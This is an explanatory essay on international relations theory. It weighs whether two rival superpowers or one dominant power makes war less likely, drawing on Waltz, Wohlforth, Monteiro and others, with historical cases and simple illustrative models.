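# Two Rival Superpowers or One Dominant Power: Which Is Safer?

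## What counts as a superpower, and what counts as safe

No world government protects countries from attack, so each relies on its own arms and whatever allies it can find. The danger of war therefore depends in part on how many very strong countries there are. Political scientists have argued since the early Cold War over which number is safest. Some prefer two superpowers, each able to hold the other in check, as the United States and the Soviet Union did from the late 1940s until about 1990. Others prefer one dominant power that no country can sensibly challenge, as the United States was in the years that followed. A third group accepts that a dominant power has no equal to fight but expects it to fight many smaller wars. Some scholars doubt that the number matters much. China's rise has made the argument practical again.

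A fair part of the disagreement comes from words that different writers use differently, "superpower" and "stability" above all.

### Great powers and superpowers

A great power is a state strong enough to compete militarily and politically with the strongest state in the world, though it need not be equally strong. In *Back to Bipolarity* (2024), Lind compared the great powers of 1820 to 1990 and found that they often trailed the leader badly, some with only a quarter or a third of its gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what an economy produces in a year). The Soviet Union at its peak had about 44 percent of American GDP, yet it competed militarily and diplomatically with the United States for decades.

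Scholars also call a great power a "pole", hence the words unipolar, bipolar and multipolar. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) gives the usual two-part definition. A pole commands an especially large share of the resources that states can use to get their way, and it excels in every kind of resource: population and territory, natural resources, economic capacity, military might, and the competence of its institutions. The second part is harder to meet. Lind judges that Japan and Germany have economies of great-power size, but leaves them off the list because they seem unlikely to build armed forces to match.

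"Superpower" is a newer term. William Fox used it in the title of a 1944 book to describe the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. Britain soon lost that status. A decade later, Hans Morgenthau explained that the label suited the other two because they were far stronger than the next-ranked power. A superpower is a great power with worldwide reach that is far stronger than the states ranked below it. A country clearly weaker than the first can still qualify if it is far ahead of the third.

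### One, two or many

An order with one great power is unipolar, an order with two is bipolar, and an order with three or more is multipolar.

| Period | Great powers | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Four or more | Multipolar |
| From 1945–50 to 1989–91 | United States, Soviet Union | Bipolar |
| After 1989–91 | United States | Unipolar |
| Today | Disputed | Disputed |

Scholars largely agree on the first three rows, as Ikenberry and colleagues observe, though the dividing dates are imprecise. Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011) ends the Cold War in 1989, when the Soviet Union let its client states in Eastern Europe choose their own course. Another natural date is December 1991, when the Soviet Union dissolved. The choice affects how many wars are counted under each arrangement. The American-led campaign that drove Iraq out of Kuwait took place in early 1991, so it happened under one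 superpower if the Cold War ended in 1989, but under two if it ended in December 1991.

Lind argues that the world is now bipolar again, with China as the second superpower, while Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that the United States is still the only superpower. Joshua Shifrinson, in a reply to Brooks and Wohlforth on the Cato Institute's website, calls unipolarity "an artifact of the past". Other commentators count several great powers.

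Real orders only approximate these types. Even during the Cold War, analysts disagreed about whether the Soviet Union had all the strengths a pole should have. Ikenberry and colleagues suggest a sensible rule of thumb: the more clearly the top states stand apart from the rest, the more confidence readers can place in theories about two-power or one-power worlds. They add that the number of poles is at best a necessary part of an explanation, since it narrows what governments are likely to do but leaves a great deal open.

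### Why a sole superpower is not an empire

"Unipolar" describes how resources are distributed among states, while "empire" and "hegemony" describe which states obey others. In 2006 the United States accounted for roughly a quarter of world GDP and nearly half of world military spending. Its military spending took up about 4 percent of its own GDP, compared with an average of nearly 10 percent between 1950 and 1970. These figures, from Ikenberry and colleagues, show that no other country matched the United States in resources, but they don't show whether other governments did what Washington wanted.

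In an empire, such as Rome or ancient Persia, one state rules other peoples, who no longer have states of equal legal standing. Under hegemony, the other states survive, but one state controls their foreign policies. A sole superpower has neither kind of control. Its neighbours and rivals keep their legal equality and a good deal of freedom, especially on questions that matter more to them than to the superpower. Monteiro describes such a world as anarchic, which in this field means only that it has no ruler. If the superpower grew strong enough to control every other state's foreign policy, it would become a hegemon, and Monteiro's theory would no longer apply.

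This rules out several commonly cited cases. Napoleon came close to mastering the European continent but could not defeat the British navy. The United States looked supreme between 1945 and 1949, but the Soviet Union had stronger conventional forces on the Eurasian landmass. The long Roman peace is evidence about an empire, which is different from a unipolar system. Monteiro concludes that the unipolar world after the Cold War had no precedent, so unipolarity can be judged only from a single case a few decades long. Jervis (2012), in *Unipolarity*, also complains that scholars have little evidence about how a unipolar world works. He treats the term as a statement of fact that neither praises American power nor accuses the United States of worldwide empire.

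### Balancing and bandwagoning

A state that faces a much stronger one can resist it, which is called balancing, or side with it, which is called bandwagoning. Balancing takes two main forms. A government can build up its own arms (internal balancing) or look for allies (external balancing). Britain and France did both after German troops marched into Prague in March 1939, when they sped up their rearmament and promised to defend Poland. Hungary bandwagoned with Germany, gaining land from Czechoslovakia with German backing and joining the Axis alliance in 1940. Scholars also speak of soft balancing, in which governments hinder the stronger state by diplomatic, legal or economic means without challenging it militarily.

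Stephen Walt, who surveyed alliances across the Middle East and South-West Asia, thinks states balance against a dominant power much more often than they join it. Walt (1985) argues in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* that joining the dominant power means "placing one's trust in its continued benevolence", whereas a weaker partner cannot so easily turn on its allies. He also thinks states balance against threats more than against strength alone. A country is more threatening the greater its total power, the nearer it is, the greater its capacity to attack, and the more aggressive its intentions look. On this view, a very strong state that is far away and seems to have limited aims may provoke hardly any resistance.

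In *Bandwagoning for Profit*, Schweller (1994) objects that Walt defines bandwagoning too narrowly, as giving in to a threat. Schweller argues that states balance to keep what they have and usually bandwagon to get something they want. Hungary fits that description rather well. A state may therefore join the stronger side without fearing it, and bandwagoning is far more common than Walt suggests once it includes the search for gain.

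Whether states balance or bandwagon matters for the choice between one superpower and two. If they usually balance, a sole superpower will eventually face a rival or a coalition, and its dominance cannot last long. Conquest will also be self-defeating, because each success creates new enemies. If states usually bandwagon, success attracts followers and small losses can lead to much larger ones. American leaders in the Cold War often reasoned this way. Dean Acheson warned the cabinet in 1947 that if Greece fell into the Soviet orbit, the effects would reach Turkey, Italy, France and the whole of Western Europe. A government that believes this has a reason to fight for places of little value in themselves.

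### The two meanings of stability

Much of the literature asks which order is the most "stable", but the meaning of that word has changed, sometimes within the work of a single author. Kenneth Waltz, the theorist best known for the view that two superpowers are safer, wrote in 1964 that stability meant durability "as well as … the peacefulness of adjustment within it". By 1979 he had dropped peacefulness from the definition, so a stable order was one that lasts. In 1993 he called the earlier mixing of peace and stability an error. Monteiro, who traces this history, abandons the word.

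In *The Emerging Structure of International Politics*, Waltz (1993) uses "stable" to mean that an international order lasts, whether or not it is peaceful. Waltz judged the multipolar world to have been extremely stable because several great powers survived almost any upheaval, and only the Second World War ended that order. But the multipolar world was also prone to war. The two-power world that replaced it was less stable in Waltz's sense and more peaceful, so reading "stable" as "peaceful" reverses the comparison.

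Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that American dominance was both durable and peaceful. One of these claims can be false even if the other is true. Wohlforth expected that for many decades no state would be able to take on the United States in any of the main elements of power. If Lind is right about China, that forecast has not held up, but the years of dominance may still have been peaceful.

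Durability still has some bearing on safety, because many scholars think the risk of crises and wars rises during a power transition, the period in which a rising state approaches or overtakes the leading one. Thirty years of peace would not make an order safe if it ended in a war between the old leader and its challenger. But the two-power order ended between 1989 and 1991 without a war between the superpowers, so a short-lived order need not end violently.

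### Four measures of safety

People who call an international order peaceful or safe may mean that a catastrophic war is unlikely, that great powers rarely attack weaker countries, that few people die in wars of any kind, or that small states can run their own affairs.

A catastrophic war here means a war between great powers or a nuclear one. People often treat the two as the same, but under a sole superpower only nuclear war remains possible. War between great powers is ruled out by definition, as even Monteiro, a critic of unipolarity, accepts. Below the top rank, Monteiro places the "major powers", states that cannot project force as the strongest can but can still deter an attack by anyone. Monteiro's examples are China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United Kingdom, all of which have nuclear weapons. A war between Washington and Moscow would have counted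 as a great-power war in 1980 but as a war between a great power and a major power in 2000, though the new label would not have made it any less deadly.

Wars between great powers and weaker states are far more frequent, which makes them easier to count. The weaker side is usually a "minor power", a state that cannot deter a great power by its own strength. The category is broad enough that Monteiro puts both Japan and the Pacific island of Niue in it. The bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003 are wars of this kind, and they are central to Monteiro's theory that unipolarity draws the sole superpower into conflict. However, a tally of such wars shows little about their size, because an air campaign of some weeks and an occupation of many years each count as one war.

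Total war deaths include those from conflicts that no great power began. Monteiro sorts wars between states into six kinds by the rank of the two sides, and having a sole superpower rules out only one, war between great powers. India and Pakistan, both major powers, fought in 1999, and Ethiopia and Eritrea, both minor powers, fought from 1998 to 2000. Any count of the dead should also include civil wars, which fall outside the six kinds, and proxy wars, in which rival great powers back opposing sides without fighting each other directly. The results also depend on whether researchers count only battle deaths or include deaths from hunger and disease, and on whether they divide by the world's population.

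Great powers can coerce other states without fighting them. Lind's examples include carving out spheres of influence, undermining governments that will not cooperate, and supporting coup plotters. Under Soviet control, Eastern Europe saw little war between the late 1940s and 1989, but its governments had almost no say in which side they were on. A well-run empire might be the best arrangement on the first three measures and the worst on coercion.

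Whether the Cold War or the period after it was safer depends on how much each kind of harm should count. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other openly, but they lived with the possibility of nuclear war, armed opposing sides in other people's conflicts, and kept their client states under control. After 1991 the United States had no equal rival, and several scholars, including Waltz, warned that it would be tempted to use force against smaller countries.

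Past death counts are weak evidence about the risk of nuclear war, which makes it harder to judge which international order is safer. Suppose, with invented figures, that one order has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a nuclear war that kills 300 million people, an average of 300,000 deaths a year. A second order has no such risk, but its small wars kill 100,000 people every year. The second is safer by this measure. Yet the first has about a 96 percent chance of going 45 years without a nuclear war, and a historian looking back would then find no deaths under it and 4.5 million under the second.

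## The case for two superpowers

Kenneth Waltz made the best-known case for two superpowers in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964) and developed it in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He did not expect the two to get along. The arms that make one state feel safe make others feel less safe, a problem political scientists call the security dilemma. Two states far stronger than all others will therefore fear each other, whatever their leaders intend. Waltz argued that they would still handle dangerous events better than five or six powers would. He compared them with the several great powers of Europe that went to war in 1914 and 1939.

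### How two rivals keep watch

When there are several great powers, it may be unclear which of them should respond to trouble in a distant country. In September 1938, as Germany threatened Czechoslovakia, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain described the crisis as a quarrel in a faraway country between people of whom the British knew nothing. Waltz remarks in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988) that Harry Truman could hardly have said that about Korea in June 1950. Americans probably knew no more about Koreans than Britons had known about Czechs, but North Korea was a Soviet client. With only two superpowers, a gain for one looks like a loss for the other, so neither can ignore any region.

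Neither superpower can leave it to another state to resist its rival. Where several powers face an aggressive one, each would prefer that another stop it. John Mearsheimer, who also ranks a two-power world as the most stable, thinks this "buck-passing" is even more common than balancing, according to *The Best Defense*, a review of his 2001 book in The National Interest. A state that passes the buck successfully ends up stronger than both the aggressor and whoever fought it. An ambitious government can exploit buck-passing by keeping each demand just small enough that its opponents don't unite. Waltz thinks Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg and Adolf Hitler, the German leaders before the two world wars, both hoped that no united opposition would form. Soviet leaders had less reason to hope for this, because the only state able to stop them had no other state to leave the job to.

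The two superpowers also compete over much more than territory. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, the United States set up a space agency and approved federal money for science teaching within a year.

Two rival powers resist each other's moves, which causes repeated crises, and Waltz counts this in favour of a two-power world. A crisis happens when one state is determined to resist a change that another is trying to make. Where interests conflict, he writes, "the absence of crises is more worrisome than their presence". In March 1936 German troops marched into the Rhineland, which the peace settlement had closed to them, and France and Britain did not stop them. The calm that followed left Germany better placed to make its next demand. In the early Cold War, each side responded to almost every move by the other. When communist guerrillas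 fought in Greece, Truman promised aid to governments resisting such insurgencies. As Moscow tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, Washington paid for Western Europe's recovery and joined an alliance to defend it. When the Western powers planned a West German state, the Soviet Union cut the land routes to West Berlin. The United States and Britain avoided a fight on the roads by supplying the city by air for almost a year, and Moscow lifted the blockade.

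Each superpower also knows in advance who its main opponent will be. Waltz (2000) repeats the point that competition among many powers is more complicated because there is more uncertainty about how strong each side is. If one of five great powers attacks another, each of the remaining three may help the attacker, help the victim or stay out, which makes 27 possible line-ups, compared with only one when there are two great powers.

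Korea supports Waltz's argument less well than he suggests. In January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson described a line in the Pacific that the United States would defend, and South Korea lay outside it. Joseph Stalin approved the North's invasion plan that spring, apparently expecting the Americans to stay out. He knew the United States was his rival but misjudged whether it would fight for South Korea. When there are only two great powers, each knows who its main enemy is, which was much less clear in 1914 and 1939 and was a large part of the trouble then, but there is still much uncertainty about what that enemy will fight for.

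### Why allies matter less to a superpower

Waltz's other main argument is that a superpower supplies most of its own strength, so its allies cannot drag it into a war. A great power among equals depends more on its allies. In 1914 Germany had one dependable ally among the great powers, Austria-Hungary, and if that empire broke up, Germany would stand alone in the middle of Europe. After a Serbian-backed assassin killed the heir to the Austrian throne, Berlin promised Vienna its support. Austria-Hungary then made demands that Serbia could not fully accept, rejected a conciliatory reply and prepared to invade. Russia mobilised, Germany put its war plan into effect, and France could not stand aside while Germany defeated Russia. In such alliances, Waltz argues, the weaker or more reckless partner tends to set policy for its whole side.

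The United States could be stricter with its allies, as it was in 1956 when it forced Britain and France to give up their attack on Egypt at Suez. It could also lose allies and remain a superpower. China, the world's most populous country, left the American camp in 1949 and fell out with the Soviet Union around 1960, but the United States and the Soviet Union remained the two strongest states throughout. Waltz describes the difference as trading the freedom to choose allies for the freedom to choose strategy. Among several powers, a government must shape its strategy to please the allies it chooses. With two superpowers, the allies have nowhere else to go, so their leader doesn't have to shape its strategy around them.

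He extends the point to trade. Great powers tend to be larger when there are fewer of them, and larger countries do proportionately less business abroad. The United States and the Soviet Union traded very little with each other, so they had fewer economic quarrels than Britain, France and Germany had before 1914. This seems to have more to do with those particular countries than with there being only two superpowers. Two superpowers can trade heavily with each other, and whether that makes conflict less likely or gives them more to argue about is a separate dispute.

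The two main arguments are in tension, because if no ally matters much to a superpower, it has little reason to care about every gain its rival makes. The Vietnam War shows what can happen when a government believes that every gain matters. South Vietnam added almost nothing to American strength and could not have forced Washington to act by threatening to change sides. American leaders sent troops anyway, largely because they feared the effects of its fall elsewhere. Waltz is probably right that allies cannot drag a superpower into war as Austria-Hungary dragged Germany, but a superpower may still go to war for a weak ally because it worries about the other superpower.

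### Overreaction and miscalculation

Waltz accepts that two rival superpowers tend to overreact, but he considers this much less serious than the miscalculation typical among several powers, when governments misjudge who will fight or leave a danger to others until it has grown too large. In his view, miscalculation lets events run on until the great powers are at war, while overreaction at worst wastes money on unnecessary arms and perhaps leads to limited wars. He also thinks overreaction partly corrects itself, because the risk of recklessness is obvious when each superpower has a single dangerous opponent. He observes that the United States and the Soviet Union, both traditionally isolationist and known for impulsiveness, became cautious whenever it mattered.

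The main objection is that two superpowers chronically overreact, because each has a single rival to study and reads every change as a gain or a loss. American military spending rose from about 5 percent of GDP in 1950 to about 14 percent in 1953, although the Korean War, which set off the increase, began in a country Acheson had left outside the American defence line six months earlier. Waltz noticed that the arms race continued after both sides had a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Both kept piling "weapon upon unneeded weapon", although further weapons added no security. He called this a puzzle and looked for the answer in the two countries' domestic affairs. A critic may reasonably suspect that having a single rival to measure oneself against was part of the cause.

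Arms races may also make war more likely. Stephen Van Evera argued in 1990 that two-power worlds encourage heavy military spending, and that misjudgement leads to war more easily as a result. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, cites him in *Assumption Testing* (2023), which disputes the belief that several powers are more dangerous than two. If Van Evera is right, Waltz cannot simply choose the milder of overreaction and miscalculation, because overreaction creates the conditions for miscalculation. The two faults are also hard to tell apart in the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950, American-led forces drove the North Koreans back and pushed on towards the Chinese border, believing that China would stay out or could do little, but China sent in hundreds of thousands of troops.

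The term "limited wars" also includes very deadly ones. Robert Jervis, whom the Stimson Center quotes, noted that peace among the great powers coincided with "an extremely large number of wars in the Third World". The wars in Korea and Vietnam were limited for Washington and Moscow, but each killed more than a million people. Waltz is therefore ranking the two faults by their risk of war between great powers. Someone who cares mainly about the total number of deaths could accept his account of 1914 and still doubt that overreaction is the lesser evil.

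Even on war between great powers his evidence is thin, since the Cold War is the only two-power order he examines at length. By 1988 he doubted that having two superpowers could by itself explain why they never fought, and he attributed much of the peace to nuclear weapons. The Stimson Center calls the evidence against worlds of several powers "mostly circumstantial" and cites the settlement of 1815 as a peaceful example. Great powers still fought after 1815. Britain and France fought Russia in the Crimea in the 1850s, and Austria, France and Prussia fought one another in three more wars between 1859 and 1871. But there was no war on the scale of the First World War for a century, which is longer than the Cold War lasted.

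### The case for more than two

*Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (Deutsch and Singer, 1964), published in the same year as Waltz's essay, gives two reasons for preferring several powers. The first is that among several powers, an opponent on one issue is often a partner on another, so governments have reasons not to push a quarrel too far. When there are only two camps, the same countries face each other on every issue, and each camp comes to regard the other simply as the enemy. Haas (1970) calls this argument the "interaction opportunity" hypothesis.

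Wayman (1984), in *Bipolarity and War*, describes how such ties might work. Egypt and Saudi Arabia were on opposite sides of the war in Yemen in the 1960s, but both were hostile to Israel. Countries in neither camp can also be useful. In 1968 the United States and North Vietnam both agreed to hold talks in Paris. Cross-cutting ties give governments reasons for restraint, but also more quarrels to exploit. Wayman warns that a government under pressure on one issue may stir up another to split its opponents. The Soviet Union, for example, had little to offer Arab governments that disliked communism, so it won friends among the more militant ones by arming them against Israel.

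Deutsch and Singer also argue that adding powers makes armed conflict less likely because a government's attention is limited. If a government must devote some minimum share of its attention to a rival before the two slide towards armed conflict, more powers help by reducing the share each rival gets. With two great powers, each can give the other all of its attention, but with five, the average share is a quarter. That makes it harder to sustain an arms race in which each side responds to the other's every increase.

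Waltz accepts that attention becomes divided but draws the opposite conclusion, that governments watching four rivals will misread some of them. Posen (2009) describes an incentive against such carelessness. "Isolation is perhaps the most dangerous situation in multipolarity," he writes, so states will watch coalition-building closely and constantly. Attention also need not be divided evenly. Britain and Germany ran a naval race against each other before 1914 even though there were other great powers to watch. Deutsch and Singer, who preferred a world of several powers, thought that such worlds also break down in the long run, though tight two-bloc worlds are considerably less stable. They hoped that a gradual move away from two blocs might gain some time if nuclear weapons did not spread too fast.

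Distinguishing the strength of states from their alliances resolves some of this disagreement. Wayman calls a world "power bipolar" when two hostile states are strong enough to defend themselves without help, and "cluster bipolar" when nearly all states belong to one of two hostile camps. The two need not go together. During the Second World War there were two camps but several great powers, and Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union badly needed one another. By the early 1970s there were still two superpowers, but their camps had loosened. Waltz's argument about self-reliance concerns strength, while Deutsch and Singer's argument about cross-cutting ties concerns camps, so both can be right.

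Wayman compared the two measures with the record of wars between 1816 and 1965. In both centuries, wars tended to be smaller when strength was concentrated in two powers. Two tight camps were associated with more war in the twentieth century but not in the nineteenth. These correlations are weak evidence because the period included few different international orders, but they suggest that the worst arrangement is several equal powers in two tight camps, as in 1914, and that two superpowers are safer when some countries remain outside their blocs.

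### Counting the rivals

Much of the preference for two powers over many comes from counting the possible rivalries. Each of *n* great powers can fall out with *n* − 1 others, and each rivalry involves two powers, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible rival pairs. Five great powers make ten pairs, two make one, and one makes none.

If every pair were equally likely to fight, five powers would have ten times as many wars between them as two. Deutsch and Singer would reply that the pairs are not equally dangerous, because rivals who are busy elsewhere give each other less trouble. Whether this offsets the larger number of pairs depends on how fast the danger falls. The table assumes that each power divides its attention equally among the others and sets the danger of war between two powers at 1. The figures are only an illustration.

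| Great powers | Rival pairs | Attention per rival | Danger if all pairs are equally risky | Danger if risk falls in step with attention | Danger if risk depends on both sides' attention multiplied together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | All | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | A half | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 10 | A quarter | 10 | 2.5 | 0.625 |

If the risk in each pair falls only in proportion to attention, five powers are still two and a half times as dangerous as two. The last column assumes that a quarrel gets out of hand only when both sides are concentrating on it. With each side giving the quarrel a quarter of its attention, the risk in each pair falls to a sixteenth. The ten pairs then add up to ten sixteenths of the risk between two powers, so on this assumption five powers are safer than two. Waltz and his critics in effect disagree about which column is closest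 to the truth, and neither side's examples settle the question.

The row for one power is zero in every column. Waltz was comparing two powers with many, but if counting rivalries alone makes two powers safer than five, it also makes one safer than two. Kupchan (2022) ranks the orders this way in *Bipolarity is Back*. He believes that the United States and China already form a two-power world, which he expects to be more peaceful than a world with several great powers but less stable than one with a sole superpower. Deutsch and Singer avoid this result only because their definition of stability requires, among other things, that no single nation becomes dominant. By that definition, a world with one superpower is unstable even if it is at peace.

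Some of Waltz's other reasons for preferring two superpowers also support having only one. A sole superpower depends on its allies even less than either of two rivals does, and it has no great-power enemy to misjudge. But his point that two superpowers notice and resist each other's gains does not extend to a sole superpower, which has no equal to resist its gains.

Counting weaker countries as possible opponents does not help the case for two superpowers. A sole superpower could fight any of the other 192 members of the United Nations. Two superpowers could each fight any of 191 weaker states, which makes 382 possible wars of that kind. A sole superpower would have to be about twice as ready to attack any given weaker state to start as many of these wars as two would. It might well be, if a second superpower protects weak states that would otherwise be easy targets. The case against a single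 superpower therefore has to show, by more than counting rivals, that a state with nobody to check it will abuse its power, as Waltz warned in 2000.

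## The case for one dominant power

In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), William Wohlforth argued that one great power is safer than two if its lead is large enough. The title echoes that of the 1964 essay in which Waltz preferred two great powers to several, and Monteiro calls the article a sequel. Most scholars at the time expected so much strength in one country to frighten the others into combining against it. Wohlforth thought the main threat to American dominance was that the United States would fail to stay involved abroad.

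In *Article Review 17* (2012), a review of Monteiro's work, Wohlforth wrote that his 1999 article claimed only "the absence of two big problems", not an end to war. These are rivalry for leadership of the whole system and attempts by great powers to balance against the leader.

### A contest nobody can win

The argument draws on an older idea that two states rarely fight when both can see who would win. A. F. K. Organski defended it in *World Politics* (1958) against the common view that an even balance of power keeps the peace. He argued that an even balance lets both sides hope for victory, while a large imbalance deters the weaker side from attacking and usually lets the stronger get its way without a fight. Robert Gilpin argued in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) that the world is calm while everyone can see which state ranks highest. It becomes dangerous when uneven growth makes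 a lower-ranked state strong enough to demand changes that the leader won't grant, and in the past a very large war has usually settled the new order.

Suppose two states dispute a province worth 100 to each, and each would lose 15 by fighting a war over it. If they are evenly matched, each may think it has a 70 percent chance of winning. Each then expects to gain 55 from fighting (70 minus 15), and no division of a province worth 100 can give both that much. If one state is far stronger, it may put its chance of winning at 95 percent, while the weaker state puts its own at 10 percent. The stronger state then expects to gain 80 from war and the weaker expects to lose 5, so both would prefer any settlement that gives the stronger state more than 80. Such a settlement avoids war, but it is unfair to the weaker state, which gives up most of the province.

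In *American Primacy in Perspective*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2002) apply the idea to the United States. They trace the First World War to Germany's challenge to British leadership, and the Cold War to the Soviet challenge to American leadership. After 1991 no country could mount such a challenge. The United States was about to spend more on defence than the next 15 to 20 countries combined, while using 3.5 percent of its GDP. It spent three times as much on military research as the next six powers together. They add that when no country tries to balance against the leading power, the arms races and misjudgements that come with balancing also disappear.

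The argument so far applies only to quarrels between the leader and another state. Two middle-ranking neighbours may still be evenly matched, like the two states that each expected 55 from fighting, so something else has to keep the peace between them.

### Protecting the others from each other

Wohlforth argues that the leader has both the means and a motive to calm local rivalries. If it promises to defend a country, that country has less need to arm, and its neighbours have less to fear from it. Some of the best evidence comes from Waltz, who disagreed with Wohlforth about how long American dominance would last. His *Structural Realism after the Cold War* reports that Japanese officials had indicated Japan would build nuclear weapons if American nuclear protection no longer seemed reliable. China and the two Koreas could hardly have ignored that. Waltz also accepts that American leadership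 had suppressed balancing in Europe, and quotes a senior European diplomat: "We can agree on U.S. leadership, but not on one of our own."

A dominant power can also step in after a quarrel has started. In January 1996, Greece and Turkey sent warships to two uninhabited islets in the Aegean that both claimed. American officials, including President Clinton, telephoned both governments, and both withdrew their ships. Washington had influence because both were allies that relied on it for arms. It could not end the dispute over the islets, which continues today.

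On this view, most states do better by siding with the leader than by resisting it. They get protection and access to its markets, and they can spend less on defence. Brooks and Wohlforth point out that from 1995 military spending by most major powers fell as a share of GDP, and in most cases in absolute terms. Siding with the leader in this way is bandwagoning in Schweller's sense, because governments do it for gain. They can do it without liking American power, and many complained about that power while cutting their own forces.

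### Fewer quarrels over rank

In *Unipolarity, Status Competition, and Great Power War* (2009), Wohlforth adds a reason that has little to do with security. He argues that people want high standing for its own sake, as well as for the safety or wealth it brings, so governments are more likely to clash when their ranking is unclear. A state that is strong in some respects and weak in others tends to judge itself by its strengths and resent rivals who judge it by its weaknesses.

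When one country leads in every respect, the others have fewer grounds to dispute its position and less hope of changing it. No country had such a lead in the early 1870s. Britain was first in trade and at sea, but France and Russia both had larger armies and the American economy was as big as Britain's. Germany later had the strongest army in Europe and an economy that was overtaking Britain's, yet it had few colonies and a small fleet, and its leaders demanded a "place in the sun".

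If Wohlforth is right, two superpowers are a poor arrangement because each has one obvious equal to outdo. The race to the moon and the building of some of the surplus weapons that puzzled Waltz look like attempts to outdo that equal.

The argument applies better to contests for first place than to resentment among lower-ranked powers. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, when the United States outranked it on almost every measure except the number of nuclear warheads. Wohlforth (2015), in *The Return of Realpolitik*, says that Russia's dissatisfaction with the spread of Western alliances was not new and that only its willingness to act had changed. That may well be so, but then two decades of a clear ranking had not made Russia accept its place.

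### Why the others do not combine

One objection is that weaker states can join forces. If the leader has a strength of 50 and four other states have 20 each, any two of them have 40 and any three have 60, so on paper three allies are enough to outweigh the leader.

Now suppose that ending the leader's dominance is worth 6 to each of the four states, including any that did not help. Each state that joins the alliance loses 4 through arms spending, lost trade and lost freedom to act alone. A state that expects the other three to join does better by staying out, since it gets 6 instead of 2. A state that expects only one other to join would lose 4 by joining, because two states are too few to succeed. A state gains by joining only when exactly two others are sure to join. Its gain is then only 2, so the leader can break up an alliance of three by offering any one member a favour worth 3 to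 leave.

Geography can make it harder for the four to unite against the leader. Suppose they live side by side while the leader is across an ocean, so that each fears its neighbours more than the leader. If each keeps back a strength of 5 to guard its borders, three allies can contribute only 45. All four must then join, and any one of them can wreck the alliance by refusing. If each keeps back 8, all four together contribute only 48, and the leader is safe even if they all unite. One state can't easily solve the problem by arming either, because doubling its forces alarms its neighbours long before it worries a distant leader, and the neighbours may then turn to the leader for help.

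Balancing becomes too demanding to attempt at what Wohlforth calls a "threshold concentration of power", a phrase quoted in Christopher Layne's *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006). In the example, the threshold is 80 if the four states trust one another completely, but 48 if each keeps back 8 to guard against the others. A leading state across the ocean therefore needs a smaller lead than one in the middle of the continent.

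The United States fits the description well. It has oceans to the east and west and weak, friendly neighbours to the north and south, whereas China, Russia, Japan and Germany all have strong neighbours. The states that tried to dominate Europe and lost to coalitions were mostly centrally located land powers with armies made for taking territory. Even against these states, coalitions were slow to succeed. Five failed against revolutionary and Napoleonic France between 1792 and 1809, as one member after another made a separate peace or changed sides. Russia allied with Napoleon in 1807. The coalition that finally won formed only after he had lost most of an army in Russia in 1812.

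Brooks and Wohlforth also argue that toppling an established leader is harder than stopping a rising one. Several of the countries that would have to do it were long-standing American allies with much to lose. China and Russia announced a "strategic partnership" in the 1990s, but neither made any commitment against Washington that required significant sacrifice, and both needed Western money and technology. Critics reply that soft balancing had already begun.

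One of the weaker arguments for a single dominant power is that no group of lesser powers has ever overthrown an established leader. Its proponents also say that no modern state had ever been so dominant before, which means no group had had the chance to try.

### What the leader must choose to do

In his 2012 review, Wohlforth accepted two of Monteiro's criticisms. The first was that a large lead explains why no other state competes for leadership or balances against the leader, but does not fully explain why the other major powers have had so little conflict among themselves. For that, the leader must also choose to provide security in the regions that matter most. The second was that Wohlforth's theory covered only conflict among major powers and did not connect it with wars involving minor ones.

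A sole superpower has less reason to intervene in conflicts abroad than either of two rivals would, because its strength keeps it safe even if it neglects the safety of others. In the Cold War, Washington could not ignore a Soviet gain. Waltz observes that a country's policy becomes capricious when it faces no serious threat, and gives Bosnia as his example. The United States failed to respond to the killing there until Senator Robert Dole moved to make it an issue in the coming presidential election. When the United States led the bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999, the House of Representatives split 213 to 213 on a motion to support it.

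If the United States did withdraw, it would still be the only great power, but countries such as Japan and China would have to deal with each other without an American guarantee of protection. The argument therefore supports a dominant power that keeps its promises to protect others much more strongly than it supports dominance alone.

The gap in the argument concerning minor powers is at least as serious. Iraq in 1991, Yugoslavia in 1999 and the Taliban government of Afghanistan in 2001 all refused American demands, although none had any prospect of defeating the United States. A predictable outcome was evidently not enough to prevent war. These governments may have doubted that the Americans would follow through, or thought that giving in would be worse for them than fighting.

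Wohlforth stood by his main claim. He maintained that the years after 1990 were the most peaceful on record by nearly every measure, and that any international order has to be judged against others. Monteiro had stressed that weak states have few potential allies when there is only one superpower. Wohlforth answered that reliable protectors are scarce in any system, and that alliances can spread or prolong wars. He also saw the American interventions as "permitted but not dictated" by the lack of a rival, so a government could learn from its mistakes. After Korea and Vietnam, the United States had replaced direct intervention with proxy wars and covert operations, and it might show similar caution after Iraq.

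This defence applies equally to American guarantees of other countries' security, which the lack of a rival also permits but does not dictate. If Wohlforth credits unipolarity with the peace those guarantees bring, he can't easily attribute the invasion of Iraq to policy alone.

### Whether dominance can last

Waltz and Layne had a different objection, that new powers always rise. Both predicted in 1993 that American dominance would soon give way to a world of several great powers. By 2000 Waltz was calling unipolarity the least durable arrangement, because dominant powers exhaust themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad, and because weaker states worry about what the leader will do later even if it behaves with restraint. He added that he could predict from his theory that a balance would return, but not when, and that a change that seems slow to people living through it would look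 like "the blink of an eye" to historians.

Waltz's prediction is hard to refute because it has no date, but it does name candidates: China, Japan, a European Union able to act as one or a German-led coalition, and, further off, Russia. He expected China's economy to keep growing at 7 to 9 percent a year for at least another decade, which would double it every eight to ten years. He was right to take China seriously but wrong to think Japan was closer to the top rank, and Europe still does not act as one military power.

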